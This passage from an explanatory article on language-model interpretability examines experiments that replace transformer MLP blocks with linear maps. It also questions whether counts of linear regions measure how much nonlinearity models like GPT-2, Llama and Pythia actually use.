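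Balogh then replaced the blocks one by one and briefly retrained the rest of the model after each step. Perplexity was below its original value with up to four blocks replaced and back to that value with five. Retraining on Wikipedia text improves a model's perplexity on Wikipedia text anyway, so this result doesn't establish Balogh's conclusion that the nonlinear blocks were actively harmful. In a longer experiment, perplexity fell by 13.5% with four blocks replaced and by 14.8% in a control that had the same retraining but kept all its blocks. Only a version with trained gates did better than the control, at 17.3%. The retrained models with linear blocks got worse on passages from novels, by up to 39%. So four of the 24 blocks could be replaced with little loss on one type of text, but there is no good evidence that they did harm.

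In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) removed runs of consecutive layers, including their attention, from newer models. They fitted one linear map to make up for the missing layers and merged it into the last MLP block before the gap, without retraining. After they removed a quarter of Llama 2 7B, its average score on ten benchmarks fell from 45.3% to 41.9%, or 92.5% of the original score. Other methods that retrained the model kept 77.5% to 92.0%.

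The average combines very different results. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell only from 46.8% to 46.4%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a story, it fell from 71.3% to 59.4%. On one of the ten tests, which has three possible answers, the original model scored 33.0%, about what guessing would give, so the shortened model could hardly do worse. Shopkhoev and colleagues also found that removing more of the model made retraining necessary.

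### One linear map for each input

The replacement experiments use the same linear map for every input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of the *Equivalent Linear Mappings* paper, computes a new map for each input and covers the entire model. With the nonlinear factors held fixed, as an earlier section described, the model's output is the sum over tokens of a matrix multiplied by each token's embedding. In models with up to 70 billion parameters from Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and several other families, this sum matched the real output to about one part in a million at standard precision.

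For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. The prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" has eight tokens including the start marker, so its linear description has eight matrices, or about 75 million numbers. Golden found that a few directions account for most of each matrix, and that the strongest output directions correspond to words the model might produce next, such as "most". Directions from the middle and later layers corresponded to words like "bridge" and "Golden".

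The exact match at one input doesn't by itself show that a model is close to linear, because for any function that turns a nonzero vector x into y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² also turns x into y. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because they come from the model's weights, and the same method works for each layer separately. But Golden expects them to be very different a short distance from the input, so counting them would amount to counting possible texts.

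Two inputs can have different matrices even if the model gives the same output for both. For example, a normalization step that divides a positive number by its own size always outputs 1. Holding the divisor fixed gives the map "multiply by ½" at an input of 2 and "multiply by ¼" at an input of 4. Golden's matrices could therefore keep changing across a stable region where the output hardly moves, so the number of different maps is an even worse measure of the distinctions a model makes than the number of linear regions.

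### How far a count overstates the distinctions

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) removed neurons from the last MLP block of GPT-2 small. Setting one prominent neuron to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and removing a group of 20 raised it by 2.1%. By comparison, in a ReLU block of that size in general position, removing one neuron eliminates a quarter of the regions, and removing 20 leaves about one in 320. The region boundaries matter even less than these small perplexity changes suggest, because zeroing a neuron also removes everything it adds to the output.

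Adding regions helped just as little in one of Whipp's tests. Besides the linear map, Whipp trained a small replacement block with one hidden layer of 768 GELU neurons, which can have up to 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹, on-off cells. At layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the small block explained 76.8% of the variation and raised perplexity by 4.5 points, while the linear map explained 73.6% and raised it by 4.7. At layer 1 of the Llama-style model, the small block raised perplexity by 13.8 points and the linear map by 16.2. The original GPT-2 block has four times as many neurons and avoids this rise in perplexity, so its extra nonlinearity is useful, but the benefit is far from proportional to the number of cells.

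Region counts can therefore greatly overstate how much nonlinearity a trained model uses. Between two prompts, the output of Qwen2-0.5B typically jumps once while hundreds or thousands of gates in one block change sign. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, a single affine map can replace a block that has more than 10⁹⁹⁸ possible cells, degrading performance by 1.6%.

Dividing the count by a constant can't correct for this. In Pythia-2.8B, the blocks at layers 0 and 10 have the same number of inputs and neurons, so if they were ReLU blocks in general position, they would have exactly the same number of regions. But replacing the layer 10 block with a linear map raises perplexity by 1.9%, while replacing the layer 0 block raises it by 513%.
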